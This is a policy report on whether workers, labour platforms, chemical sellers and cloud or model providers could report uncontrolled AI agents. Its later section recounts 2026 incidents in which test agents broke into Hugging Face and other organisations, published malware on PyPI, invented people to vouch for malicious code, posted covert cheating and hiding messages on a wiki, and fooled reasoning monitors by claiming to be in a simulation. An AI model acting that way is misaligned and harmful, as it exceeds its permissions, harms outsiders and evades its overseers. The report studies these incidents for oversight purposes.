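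Readers who replied to Krook's online summary of the paper objected that existing law covers much of this. They pointed out that the user in the pyramid-scheme case would almost certainly face civil claims, and that criminal law punishes some serious negligence. Courts have long dealt with people who tell an employee to make money and don't ask how. There are also conspiracy laws, and a worker who ignores obvious signs of a crime gets little protection. One reader doubted that anybody could commit much crime through hired strangers without some of them realising. That seems right for the pyramid scheme, but less so for five errands that each take an afternoon.

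The objection weakens Krook's claim that nobody would be responsible, because he does not count civil liability. But a court can apply these laws only after someone has discovered the crime and identified a defendant. In the anonymous-user scenario, the police may be able to find only the worker, and Krook thinks they would have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible.

Krook's proposed reforms are also rules about liability. Users and workers would be strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safety rules would be an offence, and developers would be strictly liable for very large-scale harm. Krook also considers treating a user who loses control of an AI agent like the keeper of a dangerous animal that escapes. He thinks courts may eventually expect workers to take reasonable care with AI agents, for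 example by making enquiries before accepting a huge money transfer.

None of these reforms would require anyone to report. Strict liability could even discourage reports, since a worker who can be guilty without knowing about the crime might incriminate themselves by reporting it. A law could avoid this by making a prompt report a defence.

### What bills and platform rules require

No bill, published proposal or platform policy appears to ask workers or platforms to report AI-directed tasks to a government. The closest American bills have other purposes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes two from a package that Senator Mark Warner promoted in July 2026. The AI AGENT Act would require certain platforms to admit authorised AI agents, mainly those consumers use for shopping and similar activities. The Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting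 AI safety incidents. An earlier bill on labour platforms, from July 2025, would require companies to tell workers about pay and monitoring, according to NELP's *Federal Bill Would Level the Playing Field for Workers*.

Platforms have ways for workers to complain. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, points workers to a "Report this HIT" link (a HIT is a single task). Airtasker's *Community Guidelines* mention a similar button, and Upwork's *Trust & Safety* page says that users can report suspicious activity. These reports go to the company and are mostly about breaches of its rules, which a lawful errand from an uncontrolled agent might not break.

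### The duty to report sales of explosives ingredients

The closest duty already in force on online marketplaces concerns chemicals. Fertiliser, nail-polish remover and cleaning products often contain substances that people can misuse to make explosives. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions in the chemicals it lists. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds, considering all the circumstances, to suspect that the chemical is intended for making explosives illegally. The regulation draws particular attention to a customer who:

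- seems unclear about what the chemical is for
- seems unfamiliar with that use or can't plausibly explain it
- wants a quantity, combination or concentration that is uncommon for legitimate use
- won't provide proof of identity, address or, where relevant, business status
- insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash

The seller or marketplace must report within 24 hours of deciding that the transaction is suspicious, compared with 30 days for American banks, and include the customer's identity if possible. The seller can choose whether to refuse the sale, but must report attempted purchases as well as completed ones. Marketplaces also need "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures for detecting such transactions. Each country must have a contact point available day and night, and sets its own penalties.

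If the fertiliser in Krook's example contains one of the listed chemicals, this duty already covers the sale. A hired shopper who doesn't know what the fertiliser is for fits the first two descriptions on the list, so the shop may be more likely to notice something than the worker or the labour platform. The shop has an easier job because legislators have told it which products to watch. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous errands, and most kinds of errand are almost always harmless.

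Checking customers is harder. Hübelbauer (2026), in *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, points out that sellers can ask for identity documents but can't verify them, and argues that the rules make it too easy to pose as a business with a legitimate need.

The best evidence of how often sellers of explosives precursors report suspicious transactions comes from the Netherlands. *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven* (Kruize and Gruter, 2021) found that the responsible police unit registered 407 suspicious transactions from 2017 to 2020, about 100 a year, under an earlier version of the regulation. Yet some businesses said they each made dozens or even hundreds of reports a year. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless most of the businesses' reports were about drug ingredients, which go to the same hotline. Under the current regulation, the hotline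 had received 68 reports in 2022 by the time the justice minister answered questions from the Dutch parliament that November (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Kuik (CDA)*, 2022).

Dutch financial reporting is on a different scale. According to FIU-Nederland's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch financial intelligence unit, institutions reported 3,055,362 unusual transactions in 2025, 40 percent of them based on the institution's own judgment rather than a fixed criterion. The unit declared 92,043 transactions suspicious.

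So a duty based on suspicion doesn't have to produce millions of reports, at least when it covers a short list of products. But the low number of reports could also mean that sellers miss many suspicious purchases. In 2022 journalists at a regional broadcaster easily bought chemicals that are legal to sell but subject to the reporting duty, and the minister acknowledged that staff training needed continued attention.

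Dutch trade associations have made it easier for shop staff to decide when to report by setting quantity limits. Chemists sell no more than three bottles of acetone at a time, have adapted their tills to enforce this, and report attempts to buy more. This makes part of a suspicion-based duty work much like threshold reporting, which people can evade by staying under the limit.

An earlier document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, records that some businesses were already reporting before the Dutch law took effect in 2016, and that many changed what they sold after an awareness campaign. Reports increased across EU member states under the earlier regulation, according to a European Parliament summary of a European Commission review.

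These counts don't show how many reports led to an investigation, and the Dutch ones don't separate online marketplaces from shops. A fuller evaluation was due by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission doesn't appear to have published it. It was still in progress in November 2025, according to the Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

### What a worker risks by reporting

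Suppose a worker accepts $25, the median pay on RentAHuman, to photograph the side door of an office building, but on the way she starts to wonder why anyone would want the picture. If she reports the task and goes home, she loses the $25. She may lose it even if she takes the photograph first. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, reserves the right to withhold funds when it suspects that a transaction breaks its rules, and it can suspend anyone who helps others break them. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* treats taking part in a prohibited task as a violation, so a worker who reports a prohibited task she has completed also reports her own violation. The report would probably also take longer than the errand if it took the two hours that FinCEN estimates for a SAR.

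Reporting could also worsen her legal position. She is probably an innocent agent as long as she suspects nothing, but a report is evidence that she suspected something. If she finished the job anyway, a prosecutor could use the report against her. A safe harbour like the one American banks have would not solve this, because it doesn't protect against action by the government.

The British consent system is a better model for freelancers, since a bank that reports a transaction before going ahead can gain protection from a criminal charge. A version for freelancers could protect those who report before doing a task or, if they have already done it, as soon as they become suspicious. It would have to exclude workers who knew about the crime from the start. Freelancers would also need the platform to pay them for work they reported in good faith, keep their accounts open, and withhold their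 names from clients, who may know where they live.

Paying people to report is harder to get right. With a flat reward of $25, workers could earn as much by reporting an errand as by doing it, and friends could post odd tasks for each other to report. The government could pay only for reports that prove correct. But if only about 0.9 percent were correct, as with the screening test in the earlier example, the reward would have to be roughly $2,800 to be worth $25 per report on average. Guaranteeing the worker's normal pay is cheaper and gives her less reason to make something up.

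### What a platform risks

A platform earns money from the accounts it would be reporting. Businesses might avoid a platform that reports them to the government, especially if most of its reports are mistaken, so a platform that reported voluntarily could lose clients to one that didn't. A legal duty on all platforms would remove most of that disadvantage, but they could still lose clients to competitors abroad. Platforms would also need protection from lawsuits by the clients they report.

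Platforms may not need a reward for reporting, but without a duty to report they have a reason not to investigate clients, because what they learn may make them responsible for what happens next. As long as they don't check, they can truthfully say they didn't know. Applying the banks' "reason to suspect" test to platforms would deal with this, but if fines were high enough, platforms would also have the same motive to over-report that banks have.

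A platform could also turn users away to avoid the trouble of reporting. The JURIST author signed up from Iran and learned during registration that paid tasks weren't available there. The author argues that automated compliance checks often block far more than sanctions law requires. A platform with a duty to report might similarly ban all AI agents instead of judging their tasks one by one. That would shut out a shop owner using an agent to hire a photographer. It would also encourage other agents to pose as people, making them harder to find.

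### A tip line or a duty?

The Netherlands also has an anonymous tip line for crime that nobody has to use. In 2024 it passed 24,201 tips to the police, which led to at least 3,372 suspects, according to Security Management's *Stijging aantal anonieme tips leidt tot opsporing duizenden verdachten* (2025). That is about one suspect for every seven tips, a much higher yield than that of SARs at the American tax agency, although tracing a suspect is an easier result to achieve than a new investigation. People who choose to call presumably tend to know something specific. A record 777 tips were about attacks, explosives ingredients or illegal fireworks. That is several times the number of reports chemical sellers made in earlier years, but the category is much broader.

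For freelancers, an anonymous tip line looks better than a legal duty to report. A bank has a compliance department, and a pharmacy chain can train its staff and reprogram its tills, but someone who runs occasional $25 errands has no such help. The threat of a fine would probably make her report every job that seemed odd, or stop taking such jobs. An anonymous tip takes her little effort and keeps her name from the client. But she would eventually have to identify herself to claim lost pay or use the report as a defence, so the tip line would also need to let her give her name in confidence.

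The case for a duty to report is stronger for platforms than for freelancers. Platforms have the records and can employ people to examine them, but their commercial interests discourage them from volunteering what they find. A worker's tip would help them decide where to look. If a woman sent to photograph a building's side door told the platform, it could check whether the same client had paid someone else to find out when the guards change shifts.

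## Could cloud providers do the reporting?

An AI agent can work without freelancers, but it needs computers to run. A company that rents out computers has each customer's account, payment method and usage history, which is roughly what a bank has. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend banks' KYC checks to these companies. They worried that Chinese firms that couldn't buy the most advanced American AI chips could still rent them over the internet, and that the government had little idea who was training powerful AI models.

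### Bank checks for large training runs

The checks would apply only to customers whose projects used more than a threshold number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the number needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. By one estimate GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would have reached that threshold. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out a project's total without looking at what the customer is doing. They would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

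Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least 25 percent). It would ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it. It would keep records of what it had provided or refused, and report to the government any customer matching a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk might include being on an American sanctions or export-control list, having close ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to stop serving a customer.

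The proposal keeps the outline of the banking system but changes most of the details:

| | Banks | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an identity check | Every account holder | Customers near or above the threshold |
| What triggers a report | Facts that give reason to suspect | A match with a government profile |
| Who receives it | FinCEN | A new Commerce Department unit |
| How customers might evade it | Splitting up cash deposits | Splitting up a training run |
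| Sharing between companies | Allowed, with a safe harbour | Desirable, but antitrust law may get in the way |

The change in what triggers a report matters most. The bank's analyst had to decide whether the landscaper's deposits had a reasonable explanation, while an employee at a cloud company would mostly compare a customer with a list. Some items would still take judgment, such as whether the customer's use fits its stated purpose. But with a list, the provider has less to worry about when it decides not to report, and so less reason to file defensively. However, it may overlook anything the government didn't think to list.

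Egan and Heim also drew on the banks' experience to argue for real penalties for providers that deliberately break the rules. Regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Takáts's warning about excessive fines applies less here, because a provider with five customers above the threshold can file at most a few needless reports. The warning would apply fully if the scheme covered millions of ordinary cloud accounts.

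### Records without reports

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave compute providers four jobs:

- As securers, they protect AI models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they store basic information about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their claims about what they are doing.
- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

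Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as a related but separate task. The separation is useful because a provider can keep good records without deciding who is suspicious. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network from a rented server, investigators can ask the provider who rented it, whereas a SAR depends on somebody noticing a problem in advance.

In one of their examples of enforcement, which is close to this report's subject, a provider could disable an AI system that behaved like a computer worm, copying itself from machine to machine. They also point out that laws in several places already require providers to report child sexual abuse material. Reporting on customers whose activity may be legal would be new.

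### What a provider can see

Just by running their business, compute providers learn who opened an account, who pays for it, which chips the customer rented and for how long, and how the chips are connected. They may also know where the customer's connections come from and how much data moves in and out. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and to estimate the amount of computing involved. Egan and Heim were more cautious about telling the two apart, since both can keep many chips busy.

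Providers can't normally see what data a customer uses to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and files. Their contracts restrict that access, and some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible. Providers can ask customers what they are doing but often can't check the answer.

Suppose the shop owner's agent rents a server and runs a second copy of itself there, which she never asked for. The provider sees that her account rented a machine, that her card paid for it, and that it has been busy ever since. The record would look the same if she were running a new chatbot for her website. Unlike a labour platform, though, the provider may have years of her bills to compare with this one. If she has never rented an AI chip before, the provider can ask whether she meant to rent this one.

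### What became of the American proposals

The Commerce Department tried to put parts of this into law. Its first proposal, of 29 January 2024, implemented a January 2021 executive order on malicious hacking and part of an October 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). The proposal covered American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computers and storage that customers can use as they like. These companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities. They and their resellers would also have had to certify their compliance every year, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*.

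The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. According to the law firm WSGR, Commerce could then have blocked a customer, or set conditions on its access, if it believed the customer might use the service for hacking. None of this would have applied to an American shop owner's account, whatever her agent did with it.

The second proposal, in September 2024, would have required threshold reports from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. Every quarter, they would have reported on their own activities and their plans for the next six months. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the duty would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second with very fast internal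 connections. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about 12 days. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the reports would also have covered cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Neither proposal appears to have become law, and Commerce doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the first as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The government has revoked the October 2023 order, which removed the presidential instruction behind the second proposal and behind the AI-training reports in the first. The identity checks also rest on the 2021 order,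 so Commerce might still be able to revive them.

By late 2026 export controls on AI chips had taken over part of the job. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a rule, in force since 15 January 2026, that allows sales of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau to be approved case by case. One condition is that the buyer has KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. According to Pillsbury, the rule also calls for identifying remote customers in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

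A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires these data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a data centre needs a licence above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

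The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. These reports track where the chips go. The published summaries of the rule don't mention any requirement for providers to report an AI agent that seems to be acting on its own.

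### A server is enough

The identity checks proposed in January 2024 would have applied to foreign customers of any size. But the reporting duties in both proposals, and the data centre licences in the November 2026 rule, are aimed at very large amounts of computing power. An uncontrolled agent may need very little. Suppose such an agent rents a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which can run many of the AI models that anyone can download. At $3 per chip per hour, the server would cost about $17,000 a month, an ordinary bill for a small software company.

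Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Running all eight continuously at full speed, the agent would take about 400 years to reach the 10^26 operations in the September 2024 proposal. Egan and Heim's warning at half the threshold would come after about 200 years if their threshold were also 10^26 operations. The eight chips have about 1 percent of the computing power for which the November 2026 rule requires a licence, and the rule applies only to customers from certain countries.

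Lowering the threshold to eight chips would cover the agent but also every business that runs a chatbot. Egan and Heim warned that monitoring the computing behind all AI models would produce too much information to be useful. The resulting reports would resemble currency reports, most of which American investigators never open.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider a worm-like AI model that tries to get more computing power, perhaps to copy itself, and say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But their main scheme doesn't cover the computing used to run models, so its checks would start far too late to stop such an agent.

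They also suggest combining the scheme with the 2021 order, so that all cloud customers would get a light identity check and only the largest a thorough one. The light check would do more about uncontrolled agents than the thorough one. It could stop an agent that had money but no identity documents, though not the shop owner's agent, which uses an account she opened herself. An agent could also get around the check by paying a freelancer to open an account, much as a poster on RentAHuman offered people $15 to open email accounts.

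### Checking how a model is used

An agent can avoid renting a server by using a hosted model, but then the company running the model sees its requests. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) listed 20 controls that governments could require at this stage and rated 15 of them as deployable now, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. "Deployable" means only that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, so a deployable control might still not work as regulation.

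Several of the 15 could help with an uncontrolled agent. Providers already measure how much text goes in and out with each request, link requests to an account, and limit how many an account can send. They can also slow down, suspend or close an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days, while banks keep SARs for five years. If a victim took two months to trace an attack to an OpenAI account, OpenAI might already have deleted the most useful records.

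Ansari explains why a model's use is harder to check than its training. Few companies train large models, and those that do are easy to identify and commit to long jobs. Use consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by programs, so a request from software is not in itself a sign of trouble. Request logs, like the records Heim and colleagues describe, let a regulator follow up a particular case without asking the provider to judge in advance which customers are a concern.

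How well these controls work depends on where the agent runs. Ansari rated them against different opponents, including an ordinary user of a model and a "deployer" who runs the model for others. He found 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped one, and only three against a user with the resources of a state. An agent that sends requests to a commercial model is like the user. If it copies a downloadable model onto a rented server, it is closer to the deployer, because it controls the software that would do the logging. Only the company renting out the server could then check on it, and that company would have little information beyond the bill. If the model runs on the owner's hardware at home, there is no provider to check on it.

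These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person checked seven of the 20 ratings for readiness and agreed with five, but nobody independently checked the ratings against opponents.

Ansari also compares his proposals with monitoring in finance, medicine and aviation, and finds finance the closest match. He concludes from banking that KYC is feasible for every transaction. This conflates two duties, because a bank identifies a customer and then monitors the transactions separately. His other lessons are that regulators should keep adjusting the thresholds and that countries need to cooperate against evasion. None of his lessons covers how few SARs start an investigation, which is the most discouraging result of reporting by banks.

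### Small and foreign providers

Egan and Heim expected their rules to affect only a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, which could easily afford to comply. Rules for uncontrolled agents would also have to cover small companies, because one with a single rack of AI chips could host such an agent. A small provider could probably manage a basic identity check, since it already has to make sure that customers pay. Monitoring behaviour and writing reports would be much more work.

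Foreign competition is a harder problem. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected to the January 2024 proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It warned that law-abiding foreign customers might switch to providers outside the United States, and that the rule could undermine trust by creating the appearance of government interference.

Egan and Heim accepted that the United States couldn't do this alone for long. They proposed an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that don't meet them. The United States could press reluctant countries by threatening to withhold chips. The November 2026 rule shows that it is willing to use chips this way, at least against large Chinese customers. Doing the same for every small server would be far harder, and an agent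 could rent one in any country without a rule.

### Resellers and stolen accounts

A provider's KYC check identifies the company that holds the account, but that company may be selling access to others. The January 2024 proposal tried to deal with this by also covering foreign resellers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that resellers would have needed their own programmes for identifying customers. This should work for established resellers, because a provider can stop supplying one that doesn't comply.

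Reporting by providers works much less well in a grey market. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June about unofficial platforms that pass on requests to foreign AI models. The ministry was concerned about privacy and illegal trading in data. These platforms would also hinder reporting, because the company running the model may see only the relay's account, with thousands of people's requests mixed together. It could suspend the account, but it couldn't tell which person had sent a particular request, or whether an agent had.

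Stolen accounts defeat identity checks in a different way, because the documents on file are genuine and belong to the victim. The provider has to rely on a change in behaviour, as banks do with stolen cards. If an account suddenly rents expensive chips from a new location, the provider has good reason to contact the account holder, though not through the account itself, because whoever is using it might answer. This would also help with an agent that had exceeded its instructions. The provider wouldn't need to know whether a thief or an agent had rented the chips, because in either case the account holder could say that she hadn't approved the rental.

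A careful agent could also spread its rentals over several providers, so that each saw only a small, ordinary customer. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would help if the agent used the same identity with every provider, but not if it used a different stolen identity with each. American banks, which already have permission to share information, make little use of it.

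### Privacy

Most customers have good reasons not to want a cloud company looking at their work. Egan and Heim warned that intrusive rules would provoke a strong reaction from the industry, citing Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. They proposed using only the information that providers already need for billing. This works well for large training runs, which stand out on a bill, but less well for a single server, because the bill doesn't show what the server is doing.

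Companies that run models have the information, but it is more sensitive. Ansari writes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and debts, which reveals much more than a bank statement does. They could limit the intrusion by reporting only the account, the times and the reason for concern, not the text of requests. Investigators would then need separate legal authority to get the rest. Search-and-seizure law may limit what the government can demand even in the first report.

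### Providers with a stake in their customers

Cloud companies also have financial reasons not to report some of their most important customers. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies own large data centres or have partnerships with companies that do, as OpenAI does with Microsoft and Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. If a partner's agent got out of control on the provider's machines, reporting it could damage a business the provider had invested heavily in. An AI company that owns the machines would be reporting on itself, which is a matter for developers' incident reports.

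Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own computers, so that it can't avoid them by claiming to have no customer. Egan and Heim suggest government spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations. Banks must report insiders' crimes of any size, which is a useful precedent because a bank has at least as much reason to keep those quiet. A similar rule for cloud companies could remove any minimum size when the customer is a partner or part of the same company. The rule would still depend on the provider admitting what it knew, so spot checks would matter most for customers the provider was especially reluctant to report.

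## Who noticed when AI agents acted beyond their instructions in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in their tests had done things to outsiders that nobody had approved. These are the best-documented cases of uncontrolled AI agents so far, and they give some idea of who is in a position to report such cases.

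| Incident | Began | First to notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April (the earliest) | Anthropic | 24 July |
| A fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic | August |
| Agents in AISI's tests target real people | 25 July | AISI | 28 July |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | Probably the wiki's moderator | June |

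### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months before the incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, agents in training at OpenAI started leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its own teams saw signs of both in late May. The staff who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June (Casar).

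From 10 July, agents trying to do better on a cybersecurity test used login details they had found online to get into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, according to an independent analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring software, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't know which model the system used or who was running it.

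Forlini recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look into its own agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the break-in. It said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, as The Record points out in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) correctly wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had found it first.

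Neither company could have written a complete report by itself on 17 July. Hugging Face knew that an AI had broken in, but not whether a person had told it to. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and logs, which showed that nobody had, but it hadn't connected them to the break-in. A bank in Hugging Face's position could file a SAR with the suspect marked "unknown", which would adequately report the crime but wouldn't identify an uncontrolled agent as the cause.

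OpenAI later found that its agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other online services. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

### Cases that only a search turned up

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told to break into fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

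Casar pointed out in a second letter that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months. He saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught them (Casar, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic hadn't said whether it had told any government body about its models' unauthorised actions over the past year.

The review had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other case as serious. The four known incidents came from seven runs. At 20 minutes per transcript, the time FinCEN assumes for bank cases, people would have needed about three million hours to review the flagged transcripts. Realistically,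 the job had to be done by AI, using transcripts that only the developer had.

An AI reviewer can also be misled. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the old cases, those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. A bank analyst can make the same mistake when a customer gives a plausible explanation.

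In that case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. So an outsider dealt with the immediate danger without needing to know whether the author was a person or an AI. Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it reviewed the transcripts in July.

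AISI was much faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations since 25 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this had happened, before publishing its account on 4 August.

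In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer refused the code. Much like a freelancer given an odd errand, the volunteer could judge the request but not see who was behind it. The refusal prevented the harm, but AISI learned of the problem from its own alert.

AISI has no product to sell and was testing other organisations' models, so it had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic by disclosing the incident. But it admits that general security monitoring caught the agents after the fact, because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. The security company Irregular, another outside tester, identified a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office.

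### The German wiki

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, into a message board. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits since May, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing, according to the article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* puts the number of agents in the thousands, but Reuters gave a figure only for the edits.

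The wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by making backup pages. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up. Reuters couldn't reach the operator, so it isn't clear whether anyone running the site realised that the posts came from AI agents. Thousands of strange posts probably look like spam to a moderator, and few people would think to report spam to a government.

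Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the web for stray agents. The posting speed suggested AI, and about half of the usernames hinted at OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September without saying when it had learned of it, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters several days later that the company still hadn't contacted him.

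Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that AI agents had posted on public websites. OpenAI may have noticed some of them earlier than it admitted, but there is no published account of it noticing while the agents were still posting.

### Volunteers find more sites

Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, had his AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases found on the wiki. He belongs to Swarmchasers, an online volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios. One was a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but usually couldn't tell which company was running the agents.

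Other investigators got different totals. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. They had matched text and usernames from the wiki with posts elsewhere, or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

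One investigator, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to download public crime statistics from an FBI website. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the agents got around limits on automated access but didn't break into a private database.

The volunteers started from names they already had, much as investigators do when they make a section 314(a) request to banks. Their search was quick because the posts were public and the agents kept reusing the same names and phrases. On a labour platform, most messages between a client and a worker are private, so the platform would have to run the search itself. It would also need a first example to search for. In this case, two people had found the first example by searching without one to guide them.

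### What the cases say about secret hiring

No published account of these incidents mentions an agent hiring anyone. As far as is known, the agents were in training or under test at organisations that could read records of what they had done. An agent running a downloaded model on a rented server might leave no such record with any developer. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

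Mythos 5 came close to buying a service. It needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to open the email account. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one. An agent with funds could have hired someone instead, since RentAHuman has carried listings for this kind of help. The worker would have seen an ordinary, slightly suspicious request for a phone number.

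The published accounts do not credit any labour platform or cloud provider with raising the alarm. Some of the wiki traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but Microsoft may have seen only a large customer using the web heavily. The victims and the public could see the effects, but only the organisations running the agents could check what the agents were supposed to be doing.

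### Did anyone have to report?

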